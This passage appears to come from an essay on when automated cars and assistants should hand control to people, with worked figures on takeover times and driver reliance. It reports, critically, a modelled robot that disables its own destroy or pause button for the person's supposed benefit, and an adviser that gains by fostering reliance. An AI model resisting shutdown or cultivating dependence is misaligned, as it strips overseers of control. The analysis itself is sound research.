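Slowing a car gives the driver more time to take over, just as delaying a meeting gives a person more time to respond. In the lorry example, a car that holds its speed must start normal braking 2.8 seconds after the alert to stop without the driver. By then, 43% of the young adults in moderate traffic would have taken over. If the car instead starts slowing gently at the alert, by 2 metres per second every second, it can wait 7.2 seconds before normal braking. By then, 98% would have taken over, and the car would be travelling at 68 km/h.

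In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, this plan is roughly HDA, with the slowing as D. The true gain is smaller, because drivers who see the car slowing will feel less urgency and respond more slowly. Cars behind also have to slow down. But slowing gives the driver more than 4 extra seconds, and the assistant doesn't have to decide which way to go.

Mandischer and colleagues measure the gap between what a task requires and what the person and machine can do together, and have the supporting partner close it. If a driver has 2 seconds too little to take over, the car can close the gap by making the task less urgent and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the driver.

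An earlier warning has a similar effect if the car can detect the problem far enough ahead. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* divides the takeover buffer into a safety buffer, which the driver needs for the manoeuvre, and a comfort buffer, during which the driver doesn't yet have to act. It compares the comfort buffer to the get-ready stage of a two-stage warning. In the Delft experiment, neither traffic nor the memory task significantly changed how long the manoeuvre took once drivers had taken over. This suggests that an early warning is most useful for getting the driver ready, though every manoeuvre in the experiment was a single lane change. Earlier warnings also cause more false alarms, since some problems clear up before the car reaches them.

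Keeping the person informed reduces the time they need to respond, rather than increasing the time they have. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* notes that someone taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it, which may take longer than doing the job without automation. A display that already shows the lorry, the gap in the next lane and the car's planned braking leaves the driver less to work out. Keeping the driver informed this way requires automation that can detect when it is near its limits. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett complains that most autonomous systems can't detect their limits and signal for help, so the supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong.

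A safe default, such as stopping a car or landing an aircraft, gives people time to think and lets them decide afterwards. Without it, they might be unable to use the choices they have in principle. Minimal risk manoeuvres serve this purpose in Level 3 cars. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an autonomous landing system that handled a real emergency after an aircraft's cabin pressurisation failed. Lack of oxygen can impair pilots without their noticing, so they may be unlikely to respond well even when they have many minutes.

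### Overestimating the person

Suppose the car estimates a 0.9 chance that the driver will respond within 3 seconds, when the true chance is 0.49. It then values a handoff at 90, but the handoff is really worth 49, which is 31 less than stopping. The worst version of this mistake is a handoff so late that no driver could respond in time, as when Autopilot released control less than a second before impact.

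A late handoff can also shift the blame to the person, because the log shows that they were in control when the crash happened. Pritchett points out that people can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. But someone who had control for only half a second could not have prevented the crash in that time. It is fairer to ask what they could have done from the moment they had reason to act. By that test, a Level 2 driver who had not looked at the road for 10 seconds may still be at fault, but a Level 3 driver whom the car had allowed to read would not be.

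An assistant that maximises channel capacity can hand over when it should brake, even if it estimates the person's reaction speed perfectly. Suppose it can brake by itself, which leaves the driver no influence over the outcome, or hand over when the driver has a 10% chance of acting in time. If it ignored the delay, it would count the handoff as 2 bits of human control. Allowing for the delay reduces this to 0.16 bits, but braking still scores 0, so the assistant would still hand over. The calculation also has to cover more than the next few seconds. A driver who survives can go on making choices for years, and a measure that counts those later choices would favour braking. The long-term measure that Heitzig and Potham propose does count them.

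### Underestimating the person

The opposite mistake, underestimating the driver, is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. If the car estimates the chance of a response within 10 seconds at 0.7 when it is really 0.998, it keeps control, and the expected value is 80 instead of 99.8. Keeping control also produces no evidence that the driver would have coped, so the estimate goes uncorrected.

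Some measures of control are prone to this error. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses effective empowerment, which is based on the actions a person takes rather than the best pattern of actions they could take. A driver who always leaves the controls alone while reading has an effective empowerment of 0, because an action that never varies carries no information. The driver might still be able to take over within 10 seconds.

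An underestimate of a driver's ability can also become accurate. If the break-even chance of a successful takeover is 0.8 and a driver's chance is 0.78, the car keeps control and the driver gets less practice. The driver's chance may then fall to 0.7, which strengthens the case for the car keeping control next time. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in plant operators.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a related process for an AI that only gives advice. If ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, it changes from one exchange to the next according to

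next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly each exchange builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 60% of the time after ten exchanges, and eventually 83% of the time. They are free to ignore any single piece of advice, but that freedom says little about what they will do after a long relationship.

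Oberman's model tracks reliance but not the loss of skill, which would make matters worse. In the model, an adviser can also gain from encouraging reliance. In one example, an adviser that people reward with approval does best by encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen, so a test with short sessions could miss the problem.

One remedy is to hand over for practice when mistakes would do little harm. Suppose the road is quiet with nothing ahead, so that a timely response is worth 80, the same as the car's own driving, and a late one is worth 78 because the car carries on safely in the meantime. With a 0.7 chance of a timely response, the handoff is worth 79.4, which is 0.6 points less than letting the car drive. That loss is probably worthwhile if the practice makes the driver more reliable in an emergency.

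### Estimating one person's chances

The takeover experiments give averages for groups, but an assistant has to decide about one person at one moment. Suppose a driver is attentive half the time, with a 0.95 chance of responding in time, and distracted the other half, with a 0.2 chance. If the car can't tell which, the overall chance is 0.575. That is below the break-even point of 0.8, so the car should always act by itself, for an average score of 80. With a perfect camera, it could hand over only when the driver is attentive, which would raise the average to 87.5. With a camera that is right 90% of the time, the average would be 83.75. A camera less than 80% accurate is useless for this decision, because even a driver it labels attentive has less than a 0.8 chance of responding in time.

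When the values of the outcomes are fixed, a single decision depends only on the average probability of a successful takeover, so uncertainty about the driver is not in itself a reason to keep control. It can be a reason to find out more, for example by using an early alert to prompt the driver to look up. A designer should also lower an estimate that is probably biased upward, such as one based only on drivers who eventually responded.

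A driver's past takeover times can help personalise the estimate. If drivers differ from each other about as much as one driver varies between handoffs, then after four handoffs the driver's own average should get 80% of the weight and the population average 20%. For a driver who has averaged 2.1 seconds in a population that averages 3.3, the estimate is 2.3 seconds. But a driver with a fast record may still be asleep now, so the assistant must be able to override the estimate based on current gaze and posture. The past handoffs may also have been easier or less urgent than the present one.

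*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a rule for switching control that accounts for how likely a person is to step in. Suppose human control would reduce future costs by Δ, taking over has an effort cost of h, and the person steps in unprompted with probability p. Relying on them to step in is worthwhile only if pΔ is greater than h. The automation can instead request a handoff, which always succeeds in the model but adds a cost a. With the simulation's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, relying on the person to step in unprompted is never the lowest-cost choice if p is below h/(h + a) = 0.6, so the automation should either ask or keep control.

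In simulations of a drone descending to a target height, with no real people taking part, the rule's total penalty was 6% lower than when the simulated human stayed in control throughout and 11% lower than when the automation did. A simpler rule that handed control to the human whenever the error was large did worst, partly because it ignored the penalty for switching.

The published version of the rule does not always compare a requested handoff with doing nothing. For p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.4, it calls for a handoff with a penalty of 0.5 and a benefit of only 0.4. More seriously, the rule assumes that a person who has agreed to take over is in control by the next time step, which is a tenth of a second later in the simulation. Takeover experiments show that people need much longer.

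Estimating p by watching someone is also hard. Banik and Hovakimyan define it as the likelihood that the person overrides the automation, while *Flip-Team* (2026), another paper on the same model, defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds. The two can differ because a person's willingness to override doesn't determine how quickly they can do it. One of the proposed methods updates the estimate after every step according to whether the person overrode the automation. If each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, ten steps without an override reduce it from 0.7 to 0.24, even if the person was watching closely and saw nothing to correct.

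### The objection from paternalism

People may object to an assistant that keeps control because it considers them too slow. Adults normally have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones, regardless of how fast they react. The assistant's decision also depends on values that somebody else chose. The driver might care more or less than the designer about the risk of stopping in a motorway lane. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) consider it necessary for safety that automation can make decisions when time is critical, but they note that people may not accept this.

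When a person cannot act in time, an assistant that keeps control takes away nothing the person could have used. If a driver has had no time to decide how to respond to a lorry, an assistant that brakes doesn't overrule the driver's choice. The assistant can also choose the action that keeps the most options open. Once the car has stopped, for example, the driver can decide whether to drive on, call for help or switch the automation off. Other people's lives are at stake too, so the driver's right to take risks is limited.

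This reply is weakest when the chance is low but not zero, or when the assistant's estimate is wrong. A better safeguard is to treat asking for help separately from allowing an override. With 3 seconds left, the assistant can decline to ask the driver for help and still obey if the driver turns the wheel. Drivers then keep the right to override however slowly they react, even though the assistant's plan takes their speed into account. A slow driver may rarely be able to use that right in an emergency, but can use it whenever there is time.

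The right to override the assistant should not depend on the assistant's own calculations either. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that tries to preserve human power and can enable or disable buttons that pause or destroy it. In most cases it would disable the destroy button, because permanently losing its help would leave the person with less power. It would usually allow a pause, but not if it expected the person to pause it too often or to lose too much while it was off. An assistant that reasoned this way could therefore remove an override for the person's own good. Oberman measures human power by what people can guarantee whatever the AI does, and relates this to the republican idea of freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. On that view, an override that the assistant can withdraw gives the person much less freedom than one it can't, even if it never does.

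If a driver can always override the automation, one who has just woken up may grab the wheel and steer into another car. Asking for confirmation could prevent some of these mistakes if there is time. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. The robot does best by asking for confirmation once. If each step reduces the value by 10% instead, their formula gives a score of 0.81 for obeying at once and 0.77 for asking first. A car could therefore brake as soon as it is told to, but ask a driver who has been asleep for confirmation before letting them switch the automation off on a clear road.

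People can also exercise control in advance, when speed doesn't matter. The Friday assistants let users set rules that the software had to follow. Some users banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them what to do in certain situations. A driver could tell a car always to prefer the hard shoulder to stopping in a lane, or never to hand over while a child is crying in the back. Such rules can't cover every situation. Scerri and colleagues combined ten rules from all their users, more than any one user was able or willing to write, and these ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the software's model of a meeting. The software still had to choose what to do in most of the rest.
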